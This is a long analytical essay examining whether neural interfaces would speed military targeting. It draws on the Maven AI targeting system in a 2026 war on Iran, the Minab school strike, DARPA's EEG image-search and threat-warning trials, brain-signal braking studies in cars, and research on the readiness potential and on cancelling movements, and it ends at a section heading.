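The American and Israeli attack on Iran that began on 28 February 2026 is a recent example of fast targeting. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the United States used Maven, its AI-enabled targeting software, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That was ten times as many as had previously been possible. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reported for Newsweek that the total had reached 13,000 by the end of the first month, an average of about one every three minutes.

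These averages do not show how long anyone spent on each target. If 50 people had each reviewed different targets around the clock, they could have spent more than an hour on each one. Planners may also have chosen many of the targets before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators' time to review the intelligence is "exceedingly small", but gave no figure.

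Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, said that before software like Maven, analysts spent about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and only 3 per cent analysing it. They moved between separate systems and sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another. Maven puts the data on one map, marks possible targets and ranks the weapons that could hit them. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war.

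Cukor's figures partly support the bottleneck premise, since getting information to people took much longer than thinking about it. But better software and an ordinary screen removed much of that delay. If collecting data takes 97 minutes of a 100-minute job, eliminating that step cuts the job to three minutes. A neural interface that delivered the final order 0.2 seconds sooner would make no noticeable difference. Over a day with 1,000 targets, it would save a little over three minutes of work in total.

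Iran's missiles and drones imposed some deadlines, but the attackers set much of the pace themselves. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces, said in March that AI helped leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". Speed can matter against a mobile launcher that may soon drive away, but it matters less against a building. Feldstein said leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. In July, Cooper reportedly told officials in Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in late November.

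### The school in Minab

One of the strikes on the first day hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports 123 children killed, and Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports more than 170 deaths in all.

Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India reports that Pentagon investigators similarly found that old satellite images and AI-assisted targeting had contributed. It also reports that Palantir, the company behind Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March but had not released its findings by 26 November, so the public cannot yet check how much responsibility lies with the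 software and how much with its users.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that Semafor's sources blamed people for the strike. Public information showed a school at the site, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was a military target. It was unclear whether anyone had asked for a comparison of old and new photographs.

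If these accounts are right, the mistake happened because people received outdated information and didn't check it. A neural interface that sent the strike order faster would not have changed the order. One that wrote the target's details into an officer's brain would have written the outdated ones, unless someone had corrected the database first.

Whether speed caused the mistake is less certain, because the information was out of date before the war began and a slower campaign might have relied on it too. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths have often come from "false assumptions that go unchallenged" and that AI can speed up this kind of error. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to question the target. Lewis wants armed forces to ask for software that helps prevent civilian harm and to check the results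 of their strikes so they learn from their mistakes.

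## Detecting targets from brain signals before the viewer reports them

Analysts who search satellite images for missile launchers spend most of their time looking at fields, roofs and empty roads. In 2005 DARPA began testing whether EEG could speed up this work by detecting the moment when an analyst noticed something. It later tried a similar method on soldiers watching for intruders. Both programmes are relevant to two premises of the argument for neural interfaces, that responding by hand slows people down and that an interface reads the person's own judgement from the brain.

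### How the method works

The method relies on the P300, a positive wave in the EEG that appears about 300 milliseconds or more after a person sees something rare or relevant to the task. An analyst looking for airfields usually produces one after seeing an airfield but not after seeing a forest. Researchers combine P300 detection with rapid serial visual presentation (RSVP), in which images appear one after another in the same place, often about ten a second.

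Mathan, Erdogmus and colleagues (2008), in *Rapid image analysis using neural signals*, describe a system that the company Honeywell built for DARPA. A search with it goes like this:

1. Software cuts the scene into small images. Each covers a square 300 metres across, so a scene of 200 square kilometres produces about 2,200 of them.
2. The analyst watches the images at ten a second, in bursts of about five seconds with rests in between. There is no time to look around each image, so a target near the edge is easier to miss.
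3. A cap of 32 electrodes records the EEG, and software cuts out the stretch of signal around each image.
4. A classifier gives each stretch a score for how closely it resembles that analyst's response to a target. It has learned this from a training session with known targets.
5. Software marks the high-scoring places on a map or ranks them in a list. The analyst then zooms in on each one and decides whether a target is there.

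The fourth step is the hardest because the brain's response to a target measures only 1 to 10 millionths of a volt, while its other activity measures 10 to 100. Averaging readings from repeated showings would use up the time the method is meant to save, so the classifier combines readings from many electrodes after a single showing.

Sajda, Pohlmeyer and colleagues (2010), in *In a Blink of an Eye and a Switch of a Transistor*, explain how their system at Columbia University does this. It records from 64 electrodes and uses about 100 readings from each in the second after an image appears, which makes 6,400 numbers per image. The software divides the second into ten windows and calculates a score

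y = Σₖ vₖ Σᵢ wₖᵢxₖᵢ

where xₖᵢ is the voltage at electrode i during window k, wₖᵢ is the weight of that electrode in that window, and vₖ is the weight of the whole window. During training, the software finds the weights that best separate targets from other images.

A high score shows that something caught the viewer's attention, but not what it was. Sajda and colleagues give the example of a man with an unusual hairstyle, whose photograph might score highly when the viewer is supposed to be looking for soldiers. The signal also carries little information. If one image in 80 contains a target, learning whether a particular image contains one provides about 0.1 bits on average. At ten images a second, even a perfect detector would convey only about one bit per second.

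### DARPA's programme for image analysts

DARPA called its first programme Neurotechnology for Intelligence Analysts. Near the end of the six-year project, Seffers's *Brainwaves Boost Intelligence*, in AFCEA's magazine, described three competing systems. Teledyne Technologies combined EEG with eye tracking. Columbia University and the company Neuromatters let analysts jump to the places that had produced the strongest brain responses. Honeywell combined EEG with button presses and displayed the results as a probability map.

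In the second phase, 12 Defense Department analysts searched images covering 225 to 300 square kilometres for surface-to-air missile sites and urban helipads. They used both the new systems and traditional methods, in which an analyst zooms in and scrolls across the terrain. The programme's documents claimed an improvement of at least 600 per cent. Todd Hughes, the programme's manager, expected the technology to "at least double" the rate of searching, but said researchers would not know the exact gain until they had evaluated the final tests.

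The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces maps and analyses satellite images for the US government, was to choose which of the three prototypes, if any, to put into service. It had all three in its own test facility, and an official said that analysing the final competition could take six months. Seffers wrote before the agency had decided, so the 600 per cent figure describes a trial of prototypes, not analysts' everyday work.

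### How much of the gain comes from showing images quickly

In Honeywell's published test, seven military analysts looked for missile sites using ordinary mapping software and an EEG system. They covered 0.15 square kilometres a second with the software and 0.86 with the EEG system, nearly six times as much. At those rates, a scene of 200 square kilometres takes 22 minutes with the software and just under four with the EEG system.

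The display settings alone account for the second figure. Six of the analysts saw ten images a second, each showing 0.09 square kilometres, so they covered 0.9 square kilometres a second. The seventh, who had struggled in training, saw an image every 150 milliseconds and covered 0.6. The average for the seven is 0.86. The analysts would have covered the ground just as fast with the EEG switched off. The figure also seems to leave out the rests between bursts, the fitting of the cap and the time spent checking the marked places.

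The EEG could affect accuracy. The analysts found 96 per cent of the missile sites with the new system and 87 per cent with the ordinary software, but they also had more false alarms, an average of 3.9 compared with 0.8. Neither difference was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only seven people. Mathan and colleagues did not report how well the analysts would have done with rapid images and button presses alone.

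People can detect a good deal at these speeds without EEG. Makeig (2007), in *Phase I Analysis Report for UCSD/SoCal NIA Team*, describes early work for the same DARPA programme. Participants watched four-second bursts of images, shown at 12 a second, and could say with more than 80 per cent accuracy whether a burst had contained an aeroplane.

In *Progress Toward Adaptive Integration and Optimization of Automated and Neural Processing Systems*, Ries, Gibson and colleagues (2014) compared rapid image presentation with manual search for the US Army. Sixteen people looked for an armed soldier in scenes from a video game. When they steered a close-up view around the scene, they were 85 per cent accurate and took an average of 18 seconds to find a soldier. When they watched a series of close-ups at two a second and pressed a key, they were 99 per cent accurate, and a series of ten images lasted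 five seconds. They achieved this improvement without EEG, but relied heavily on the researchers, who had chosen the close-ups by hand. An existing program for finding eye-catching parts of a scene had tended to miss the camouflaged soldiers.

The Army researchers then added EEG in a simulated patrol vehicle. The software scored each image and showed the participant the top three, and the participant confirmed the target. At two images a second, this was no faster than steering the view by hand, but at five a second it cut the average search from 38 seconds to 14, with about the same accuracy.

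### What EEG adds to a button press

When images appear at ten a second, a viewer who takes half a second to react sees about five more images before pressing a button. Because reaction times vary, the timing of the press does not reliably identify the image that prompted it. The brain's response has more regular timing, so it can be used to locate the target more precisely. Makeig also worried that pressing a button might distract analysts from the images that followed.

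Healy and Smeaton measured this advantage in *Optimising the Number of Channels in EEG-Augmented Image Search*. Eight students and staff at Dublin City University watched 4,800 photographs of objects at ten a second and pressed a button whenever they saw a particular target object, which appeared 60 times. Software then ranked batches of 800 photographs, each containing ten targets. On average, about 3.5 of the ten highest-ranked photographs were targets when the software used only the button presses, and about 5.4 were when it also used EEG.

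The average improvement per person was 52.8 per cent. That figure slightly overstates the advantage of EEG because it uses the best number of electrodes for each participant, but using four electrodes for everyone gave nearly the same gain. At Columbia, Sajda, Gerson and Parra had also found that EEG often identified targets more accurately than button presses did. Mathan and colleagues note, however, that physical responses work better for some people.

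EEG therefore improves precision but not speed. A button press reaches the computer first, because it takes about half a second, while the Honeywell and Columbia classifiers both use one second of EEG after each image. This delay hardly matters to an analyst who will review the results a few minutes later, but in a fight at machine speed, replacing the button with one of these classifiers would make the person slower.

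A cheaper system might recover much of the lost precision by setting aside the previous five images for a second look each time the viewer pressed the button. Ten presses would produce 50 images, which an analyst could check in a couple of minutes without an EEG cap. Healy and Smeaton did not compare EEG with this arrangement.

### The threat-warning system

From 2008, DARPA also funded the Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System, which was meant to help soldiers spot distant threats. A 120-megapixel camera covered a wide arc of ground, and software picked out possible threats. A soldier wearing an EEG cap then viewed images of them at about ten per second.

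DARPA announced the results in *Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors and cognitive algorithms to improve target detection* (2012). The camera and software alone produced 810 false alarms an hour, because birds and swaying branches could set them off. When a person with an EEG cap checked the images, false alarms fell to five an hour, and the system recognised 91 per cent of targets.

This was a large improvement, but DARPA compared a system that included a person with one that did not. Someone with a button could also have rejected the birds and branches, and the announcement gives no result for that setup. The data for a comparison may exist, because *Spectral Transfer Learning Using Information Geometry for a User-Independent Brain-Computer Interface* describes an experiment from the programme in which participants wore EEG equipment and also pressed a button when they saw a person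 or vehicle. However, they watched half-second clips of five images each, so they judged only two clips a second. At that pace it is much easier to match a button press to the right clip, and EEG has less of an advantage.

The announcement also says that the tests involved 2,304 "target events" an hour, without defining the term. That is one event every 1.6 seconds, far more often than a sentry would normally meet one. If only one real intruder appeared during an eight-hour watch, at five false alarms an hour the sentry would get 40 false alarms and still have a 9 per cent chance of missing the intruder. That is far fewer than the 6,480 false alarms the camera and software would produce alone, but a weapon could not safely fire at every alarm.

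According to DARPA, adding a commercial radar raised the detection rate to 100 per cent. The radar therefore found the targets that the camera, the software and the viewer's brain had missed. DARPA said it was passing the technology to the Army's Night Vision Lab.

### Whether the signal comes before awareness

Seffers writes that the brain sends the signal "before the analyst even consciously realizes the image contains something interesting". DARPA made a similar claim about its threat-warning system. In 2010, the U.S. Air Force reported that Dahm, its chief scientist, hoped sensors in a helmet could detect reactions too weak to reach consciousness. If they were right, an interface could detect things that a viewer would never report by pressing a button. It would also read a person's response before they had a chance to consider it.

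If the claim means that the P300 appears even when the viewer never notices the target, the attentional blink is evidence against it. In this lapse, people often miss the second of two targets that appear 200 to 500 milliseconds apart in a rapid series. Vogel, Luck and Shapiro (1998), in *Electrophysiological evidence for a postperceptual locus of suppression during the attentional blink*, recorded the EEG during the lapse. The second target produced normal early visual responses and a normal later response linked to the processing of meaning. But the P300 almost disappeared when the targets were closest together, as Ptito (2008) recounts. The brain had apparently processed the target in some depth without producing the signal that DARPA's systems used.

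At ten images a second, the attentional blink can make viewers miss a target in roughly the second to the fifth image after another target. Honeywell's analysts saw neighbouring pieces of ground in order, so they might have missed a second launcher close to the first, and the EEG would probably have missed it too. Makeig suggested changing the order of the images to reduce this effect.

An experiment with 12 airport security officers supports the same conclusion. In *Through A Scanner Quickly*, Trumbo, Matzen and colleagues showed them bursts of 50 luggage X-rays at ten a second. The officers detected one kind of weapon, which had a typical appearance when seen from above, in 98 per cent of bursts, and it produced a clear P300. Another kind varied more in appearance and produced no measurable P300; the officers detected it in only 39 per cent of bursts. They missed too few weapons for a separate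 analysis of unconscious responses, so the experiment cannot rule such responses out.

Trumbo and colleagues also cite a 2011 study in which Dias and Parra found a distinct EEG signal only when viewers knew they had seen a target. Sajda and colleagues, whose Columbia system was one of the three in DARPA's competition, likewise wrote that they had "no evidence that the signals represent unconscious" processing. These findings are compatible with Healy and Smeaton's result, because EEG can help show which image a person noticed without revealing those they missed.

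Seffers's claim could also mean that the P300 comes just before the viewer becomes aware of a target. Neuroscientists disagree about when awareness occurs relative to the P300, but both main positions count against this reading. Some think the P300 marks the moment of awareness. *The performance of mind*, published in January 2026, argues that brain activity is unconscious until about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus and that the P300 reflects conscious recognition.

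*Towards a bridge between intracerebral and surface EEG signatures of conscious report* (Lozito, Lasaponara and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this view. The researchers showed ten epilepsy patients a striped patch so faint that the patients saw it only about half the time. The EEG was more positive between 350 and 500 milliseconds after the patch appeared when patients reported seeing it than when they did not. This result calls for some caution because the researchers pooled the patients' data as if it came from one person. Most of the scalp electrodes were also near the front of the head, while this positive signal, part of the P300, is usually strongest further back.

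Other neuroscientists think that awareness comes first and that the P300 reflects what the person then does with the information. *The No-Report Paradigm*, a review, describes a three-phase experiment by Pitts and colleagues. In the first phase, an unexpected stimulus appeared while participants did a task, and at least half did not notice it. The researchers then asked about it, so everyone noticed it in the second phase, though the task still did not require it. In the third phase, the task did require it. The P300 differed between the second and third phases but not reliably between the first and second, so it depended on whether the stimulus mattered to the task rather than on whether people were aware of it.

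This evidence has weaknesses too. *Neural Correlates of Conscious Motion Perception* objects that in related work by Pitts's group, participants reported what they had seen only after 600 trials, when their memories might have been unreliable. Another possible objection is that people see things less clearly when they do not have to report them. Chen, Cheng and Hsieh (2022), in *P3b Does Not Reflect Perceived Contrasts*, found that they do, but that this does not affect the size of the P300. Alain, O'Neil and colleagues (2025), in *Neuroelectric Correlates of Perceptual Awareness During the Auditory Attentional Blink*, describe another signal linked to awareness, which can appear within 100 to 300 milliseconds of a stimulus. If that signal marks awareness, the P300 usually comes afterwards.

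The cognitive scientist Howard Bowman made the best case for a preconscious stage in *Breakthrough Percepts*, a 2016 lecture. He argued that people "preconsciously locate" important items in a rapid series, even though they cannot report most of what they see. On this account, the brain searches unconsciously, but the P300 could still mark when an item reaches awareness.

A classifier could also look for signals earlier than the P300. Mathan and colleagues had found in a previous study that responses to targets and other images began to differ after about 150 milliseconds. But their classifier used much more of the EEG than the first 150 or 200 milliseconds, so its accuracy does not show that this early part would be enough. These systems mostly detect that a viewer has noticed something, possibly before the viewer's finger has moved.

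### From recognising an object to deciding on an attack

In the image-search systems, the analyst checks the images that the EEG classifier has flagged and still chooses the targets, but the classifier influences which places get careful attention. Misses are more serious than false alarms, because an analyst with a long list may never return to an image with a low score.

Sajda and colleagues preferred EEG to a button partly because people may "over-analyze" an image before they press, and they wanted a lower threshold for a first sorting. They suggested showing the next image as soon as the EEG showed recognition, to prevent further deliberation. This makes sense if someone will check the image later. But if the same signal fired a weapon, the system would act on a response that its designers had chosen partly because it involved less thought.

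A system that detects targets from brain signals would also make many mistakes. In Healy and Smeaton's experiment, nearly half of the ten highest-ranked images contained no target, even when EEG was combined with the viewer's button presses. When Sajda and colleagues used EEG to look for helipads, 9 of the top 20 images were false alarms, although computer vision reduced this to 3. Ries and colleagues combined the brain signals of five people who saw the same target from different angles. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, this raised the score from 0.887 to 0.991. Showing one person each target twice raised it from 0.805 to 0.873.

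Those methods need more people or more time, and a commander in a fast battle may have neither. Divided attention also makes detection harder. When the Army's participants had to watch two series of images at once, the score fell from 0.796 to 0.689.

Even a perfect target detector would not show whether an attack was lawful. A P300 might show that an officer had recognised a man with a rifle, but not whether the officer thought the man was surrendering, or how many civilians were in the building behind him. An attacker has to consider such things, many of which are not visible in the image. An officer looking at an old satellite photograph of the school in Minab might have produced a strong P300 because the site matched the description of a military compound, but the strike would still have been wrong.

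Ries and colleagues point out that images in real operations may show civilians as well as insurgents, and that soldiers would need to respond to the two differently. But their experiment tested whether EEG could distinguish moving people, moving objects and people standing still. EEG did this fairly well, but a person's movement does not establish whether that person is a lawful target. It is therefore reasonable to say that the interface reads a person's judgement that they have noticed something, but these experiments do not support saying that it reads a judgement that the target should be attacked. A weapon that acted on the signal anyway would also raise the question of who was legally responsible.

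### What image-recognising AI leaves for the viewer

DARPA's researchers turned to the human brain because computers were poor at recognising images. In 2010 Sajda and colleagues thought general-purpose computer vision was many years, if not decades, away. Seffers wrote that programs could not tell a peaceful gathering from a chaotic protest. As late as 2020, *A Cross-Session Dataset for Collaborative Brain-Computer Interfaces* justified using brain signals partly by saying that computer vision still generalised poorly.

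AI models can now describe scenes they were not specifically trained to recognise, including crowds and protests. Maven already marks possible targets for the Pentagon. Software can divide a search among many processors, while one analyst working at the speed of Honeywell's test would need more than 500 hours of continuous viewing to cover an area the size of Iran once.

People might still help by checking what the software flags. Sajda and colleagues tested this arrangement with five viewers. Computer vision selected 40 possible missile sites from a large satellite image. The viewers watched these mixed with 760 other images, and their EEG scores cut false alarms by about half. The complete system found targets four times as fast as unaided search, but computer vision had already done much of the searching. The software dated from 2010 or earlier, and a modern program would probably leave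 fewer mistakes for a viewer to correct. Researchers are still developing the method. *Group-member selection for RSVP-based collaborative brain-computer interfaces*, published in 2024, is about how to choose people whose brain signals work well together.

The strongest remaining reason to involve people is that they may recognise things the software has had few examples of, such as a new weapon or a launcher disguised as a lorry. But rapid viewing is poorly suited to unusual objects. The airport officers missed most of the weapons that didn't look typical, and the EEG showed no P300 for them. Viewers need a longer look to recognise such objects, which also gives them time to press a button.

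## Detecting braking and movement from brain signals before the body acts

The 2017 *Proceedings* author wanted a fighter aircraft to begin a manoeuvre before the pilot's fingers moved. Researchers have tested a similar idea in cars, where a driver's foot has to move from the accelerator to the brake before braking begins. Their experiments measure how much time a brain signal can save, which bears on the bottleneck premise. They also bear on the judgement premise, because people sometimes prepare a movement and then decide not to make it.

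### From the brain to the pedal

When someone moves without prompting, the first sign is often the readiness potential, a slow negative shift in the EEG over the brain's movement areas. It can begin more than a second before the movement. Certain rhythms over the same areas also weaken as the movement approaches. Just before the limb moves, its muscles produce electrical activity that electrodes on the skin can record, a method called electromyography (EMG).

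An emergency adds earlier steps because the driver is reacting to something. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* (Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues, 2016) describes the sequence when the car in front brakes hard. The back of the driver's brain responds to the flash of the brake lights, a P300 follows as the driver registers that the flash matters, and the readiness potential appears as the driver prepares to press the pedal. The car can take about a second to start slowing down, even if the driver decided to brake several hundred milliseconds earlier.

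A classifier trained on examples of emergency braking and ordinary driving turns these signals into a command, much as in the image-search systems. As the car moves, the classifier repeatedly calculates a new score from the last second or so of EEG. If the score passes a threshold, the car brakes. Lowering the threshold makes the car brake sooner but also more often for no reason.

### The gain of 130 milliseconds

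Stefan Haufe and colleagues in Berlin were the first to describe such a system, in 2011. Eighteen people drove a simulated car for three 45-minute blocks at 100 kilometres an hour, 20 metres, or about 0.7 seconds, behind another car. Every 20 to 40 seconds the car in front braked sharply, and they had to brake at once to avoid hitting it. According to TU Berlin's description of the data, the researchers recorded EEG from 59 points on the scalp, EMG from the shin and knee of the right leg, and the positions of the pedals.

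A simulated assistance system that used all these signals detected emergency braking about 130 milliseconds earlier than one that used only the pedals. At 100 kilometres an hour a car covers 27.8 metres a second, so the gain in distance is

27.8 m/s × 0.13 s ≈ 3.6 metres.

Haufe and colleagues give 3.66 metres, presumably because they rounded the time. A car that slows by 8 metres per second every second is still travelling at about 27 kilometres an hour 3.6 metres before it stops, so the head start could turn a collision at that speed into a near miss.

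Haufe explained in *Put the brakes on using your brain power* (2011) that the 130-millisecond gain is an average over all possible detection thresholds. Some of those thresholds would produce far too many false alarms for a real car, so the average is not the gain at a specific setting drivers would tolerate.

*Electrophysiology-based detection of emergency braking intention in real-world driving* (Haufe, Kim and colleagues, 2014) found the same three brain responses seen in the simulator when 20 people drove a real car on a closed test track. In both experiments, adding EEG and EMG to the pedal signals made detection more accurate between roughly 200 and 1,000 milliseconds after the brake lights came on.

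The classifier partly detects the driver's response to those lights, but a camera or radar on the car can detect a braking vehicle without a brain signal. Many new cars already brake automatically in this way. EEG would add evidence that the driver agrees. Some assistance systems of the time took basic precautions when their sensors detected danger, but braked fully only after the driver touched the pedal. A brain signal could replace that touch. Similarly, in the most promising military version of the idea, a ship's radar would find the missile and an operator's brain signal would confirm the response slightly sooner than a button press.

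### Nissan's demonstration and the newest studies

Nissan (2018) made a larger claim when it announced its Brain-to-Vehicle technology. It said the driver would wear a device that measured brain waves, and the car would begin to steer or slow down 0.2 to 0.5 seconds before the driver did. A car going 100 kilometres an hour travels 5.6 to 14 metres in that time. Daniele Schillaci, an executive vice-president, contrasted the system with a vision of self-driving cars in which "humans relinquish control to the machines". In 2019, DARPA's Al Emondi made a similar case for commanders.

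Nissan demonstrated parts of the system in a driving simulator at a trade show in Las Vegas. Its announcement doesn't include the number of drivers tested or a false-alarm rate. Nissan said the car's early actions would be "largely imperceptible" to the driver. That would make the car pleasant to drive, but a driver who can't tell that the car acted first will also find it harder to notice when it has acted wrongly.

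The most realistic recent test took place on public roads in Durham, in northern England. Alosaimi, Alhamdan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind2Drive*, had four people drive a small electric car along the same nine-kilometre route eight times each. The best of their 12 classifiers predicted up to a second ahead, with about 91 per cent accuracy, whether the driver would be turning left, turning right or going straight. The study did not cover braking.

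There are several reasons to doubt that this classifier reads intentions a second ahead:

- The researchers discarded stretches of EEG in which the car changed from one manoeuvre to another, about 27 per cent of the total. Those are the moments when a prediction would be most useful. In the stretches that remained, a driver who was already turning would often still be turning a second later.
- Accuracy hardly changed between zero and one second ahead, although the readiness potential grows as a movement approaches.
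- Methods for removing eye and muscle signals from the EEG cut the average score from 0.87 to little more than 0.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Alosaimi and colleagues suggest that the cleaning removed useful brain activity too. But drivers look towards a junction before they turn, so the classifiers may have relied on eye movements, which a cheap camera could follow.
- When the researchers trained classifiers on the first 70 per cent of a drive and tested them on the rest, average accuracy was 36.5 per cent, barely better than guessing among three options. It rose to 73.9 per cent when they divided the data so that each manoeuvre appeared in both parts in the same proportion. A car in normal use always has to predict the later part of a drive from earlier data.

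Alosaimi and colleagues report no false-alarm rate, and they acknowledge that they did not test the system on new drivers, routes or vehicles.

Other recent work has similar gaps. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Emergency Braking Intensity Prediction Using Blind Source Separation*, predicted how hard a driver would be braking 200 milliseconds later, so that a car could add force if the driver was braking too gently. Compared with earlier methods, they reduced the prediction error by 8 per cent on Haufe's 2011 recordings and by 24 per cent on recordings of 14 new drivers in a simulator. But they used only the 1.5 seconds before and after each press of the brake, so the results cannot show how often the system would brake when it should not during ordinary driving. *EEG-Driven Intention Decoding* (2026) recorded the EEG of people driving a real robotic rover, and afterwards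 tested how well classifiers could predict the drivers' commands from the recordings. For commands 300 milliseconds ahead, the best classifier scored 66 per cent on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms.

Kueper et al. (2026), in *Enhancing Robustness of Asynchronous EEG-Based Movement Prediction using Classifier Ensembles*, used a more demanding test meant to imitate the control of a robotic exoskeleton. Their classifiers ran continuously through each trial, and a detection counted as correct only if it came between 0.75 seconds before a movement and 0.15 seconds after it. Anything sooner counted as early. This test is closer to what a weapon would need, although each trial still ended with a movement.

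### How a small error rate becomes a large number of mistakes

A detector that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If it wrongly detects an intention to brake in 0.1 per cent of them, it gives 36 false commands an hour, or one every 100 seconds on average.

A rate of 36 false commands an hour might have seemed acceptable in Haufe's simulator, where the car in front braked about 120 times an hour. If the detector had caught every emergency, about three-quarters of its commands would have been right. On an ordinary road, where a driver might need to brake that hard once in 100 hours, the same detector would give 3,600 false commands for every correct one.

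Waiting for three detections in a row to reduce errors would take 0.2 seconds longer than acting on one, which is more than the 0.13 seconds that Haufe's system saved. It would also prevent fewer errors than if the detections were independent, because neighbouring detections use mostly the same stretch of EEG and tend to be wrong together.

Requiring confirmation from a second sensor works better. An early EEG detector for drivers who braked by imagining the movement had a false-alarm rate of 5.8 per cent, or about 2,100 an hour at ten decisions a second. If an obstacle sensor is wrong 0.8 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent of the detector's, both will be wrong together in about 0.05 per cent of decisions. A combined system reached that rate in a driving simulator in 2018, though its obstacle sensor was simulated. That rate would still produce 18 false commands an hour.

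The acceptable number of mistakes depends on how much harm each one does. Haufe said that false alarms in a car "could be both annoying and dangerous", and expected any commercial system to work alongside other technology. Needless braking may cause a rear-end collision, but usually it just startles the driver and the car speeds up again. If missing a real emergency does 50 times as much harm as braking for nothing, the system is worth having when it gives fewer than 50 false commands for each real one. With one emergency every 100 hours, or 3.6 million decisions, that means fewer than one false command per 72,000 decisions.

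Now suppose that the detector fires a gun, that real threats are equally rare, and that a needless shot does ten times as much harm as failing to shoot. To avoid doing more harm than good, the system can issue at most one false command for every ten real ones, or one error in 36 million decisions. Both limits are too generous, because someone whose brain signal the system ignored would still press the pedal or the trigger a fraction of a second later. The time saved is the only benefit that can offset the harm from false commands.

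### Libet and the dispute over the readiness potential

In a false alarm, the person never meant to act. An early command can also be wrong when the system has correctly detected preparation for a movement, because the person may still change their mind.

The physiologist Benjamin Libet made this question famous in the early 1980s. He asked people to move a hand whenever they felt like it, and to note the position of a spot circling a clock face when they first felt the urge. *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* recounts that the readiness potential began about 350 milliseconds before the reported urge. Many people concluded that the brain decides before the person is aware of the decision. If so, an interface could read decisions before people were aware of making them. Libet thought that a person could still veto the movement after becoming aware of the urge.

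Scientists disagree about what the early part of the signal means. *The performance of mind* points out that Libet's volunteers had consciously decided to move before the readiness potential began, since moving was their task. On this view, only their awareness of the exact moment came late.

An objection more damaging to an interface is that the readiness potential may start before the person has decided to move. Brain activity drifts up and down at random, and *Probing for intentions*, a 2025 study, describes a theory in which people with no reason to move at any particular moment do so when this drift crosses a threshold. Researchers usually align many recordings to the moment of movement and average them. This produces a smooth build-up even if the drift was random, because they include only the occasions when it crossed the threshold. A machine monitoring the signal live would also detect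 rises that fell back before reaching the threshold. If the machine acted on an early rise, it would sometimes act before the person had decided anything.

The kind of choice also matters. Nothing depended on when Libet's volunteers moved their hands. *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) compared arbitrary choices with deliberate ones in which people decided which charity would receive real money. The readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but was largely absent before the deliberate ones. The review *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* cautiously accepts this finding. If it holds for other serious decisions, the signal that the *Proceedings* author hoped to use would be weakest when an officer had thought most carefully about whether to fire.

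### How late a person can change their mind

In *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* (2016), Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues used a live brain interface to find out how late people can cancel a movement. Ten people played a game against a computer. They won a point if they pressed a floor button with one foot while a light was green, and lost a point if they pressed it after the light turned red. At first the computer turned the light red at random times. The researchers trained a classifier on the EEG from this stage, and the computer then turned the light red whenever the classifier predicted that the player was about to move.

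Players had beaten the random light in about two out of three rounds, but they beat the classifier in only one out of three. In about 20 per cent of rounds they pressed the button after the light had turned red, and in about 15 per cent their leg muscles became active but they stopped before pressing it.

In the remaining rounds, the light turned red and the player did not visibly move. These could have been false alarms, or the player could have cancelled the movement early. To tell which, the researchers checked brain rhythms that weaken before a movement and come from a different source than the readiness potential. The rhythms had weakened in these rounds but not in similar rounds where the light turned red at random times, so at least some players had begun to prepare a movement and then stopped.

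Players could cancel a movement if the light changed more than about 200 milliseconds before their muscles became active. After that they could not avoid starting to move, although they could sometimes stop the foot before it pressed the button. The readiness potential began about a second before muscle activity, so players could still cancel the movement for most of that second.

A biologist's blog post, *New paper on "free won't" and its relevance to "free will"* (Why Evolution Is True, 2016), suggests that the 200 milliseconds may simply be the time people need to react to a red light. This is plausible because people in *Temporal cascade of frontal, motor and muscle processes underlying human action-stopping* took about 216 milliseconds to stop a finger movement after a signal. The red-light experiment may therefore reveal little about how late people can cancel a movement for reasons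 of their own. It is still relevant to weapons, where the reason to stop is often something the operator sees, such as a child stepping into view.

The 200-millisecond limit is also not fixed. *Probing for Intentions*, a 2019 review with almost the same title as the 2025 study, cites an estimate of 130 milliseconds by Matsuhashi and Hallett. In the finger experiment, the muscles had already begun to respond in 53 per cent of the successful stops. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* also found that people could stop a movement after it had begun to change the force of their hand on a sensor, if the change stayed below a certain level.

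A machine that acts early takes away these chances to stop. The blog post puts the delay between muscle activity and the button press at about 0.3 seconds, which gives these rough figures for the foot button:

| When the machine acts | Time saved | What the person can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ms before muscle activity | 800 ms | Cancel before moving, or stop the foot partway |
| 200 ms before muscle activity | 500 ms | Stop the foot partway |
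| When muscle activity begins | 300 ms | Stop the foot partway |
| When the button goes down | None | Nothing is lost |

Blankertz and colleagues, whose group ran the experiment, note that the point of no return varies from one movement to the next and that it may be impossible to tell when a particular person has passed it, which weakens the case for the second row as a compromise. They conclude that "no critical actions should be triggered in this way", because the extra speed takes away people's chance to reconsider.

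An interface could also try to detect a change of mind. Mirabella (2012), in *Volitional Inhibition and Brain–Machine Interfaces*, argues that such devices need an equivalent of the ability to cancel a movement, which lets a pedestrian stop mid-step when a car appears. This could work well for a robotic arm, which can also stop partway. Because a bullet cannot be recalled, a gun would have to wait until the time for cancelling had passed, losing most of the time gained by detecting the intention early.

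### Why braking is easier than deciding to shoot

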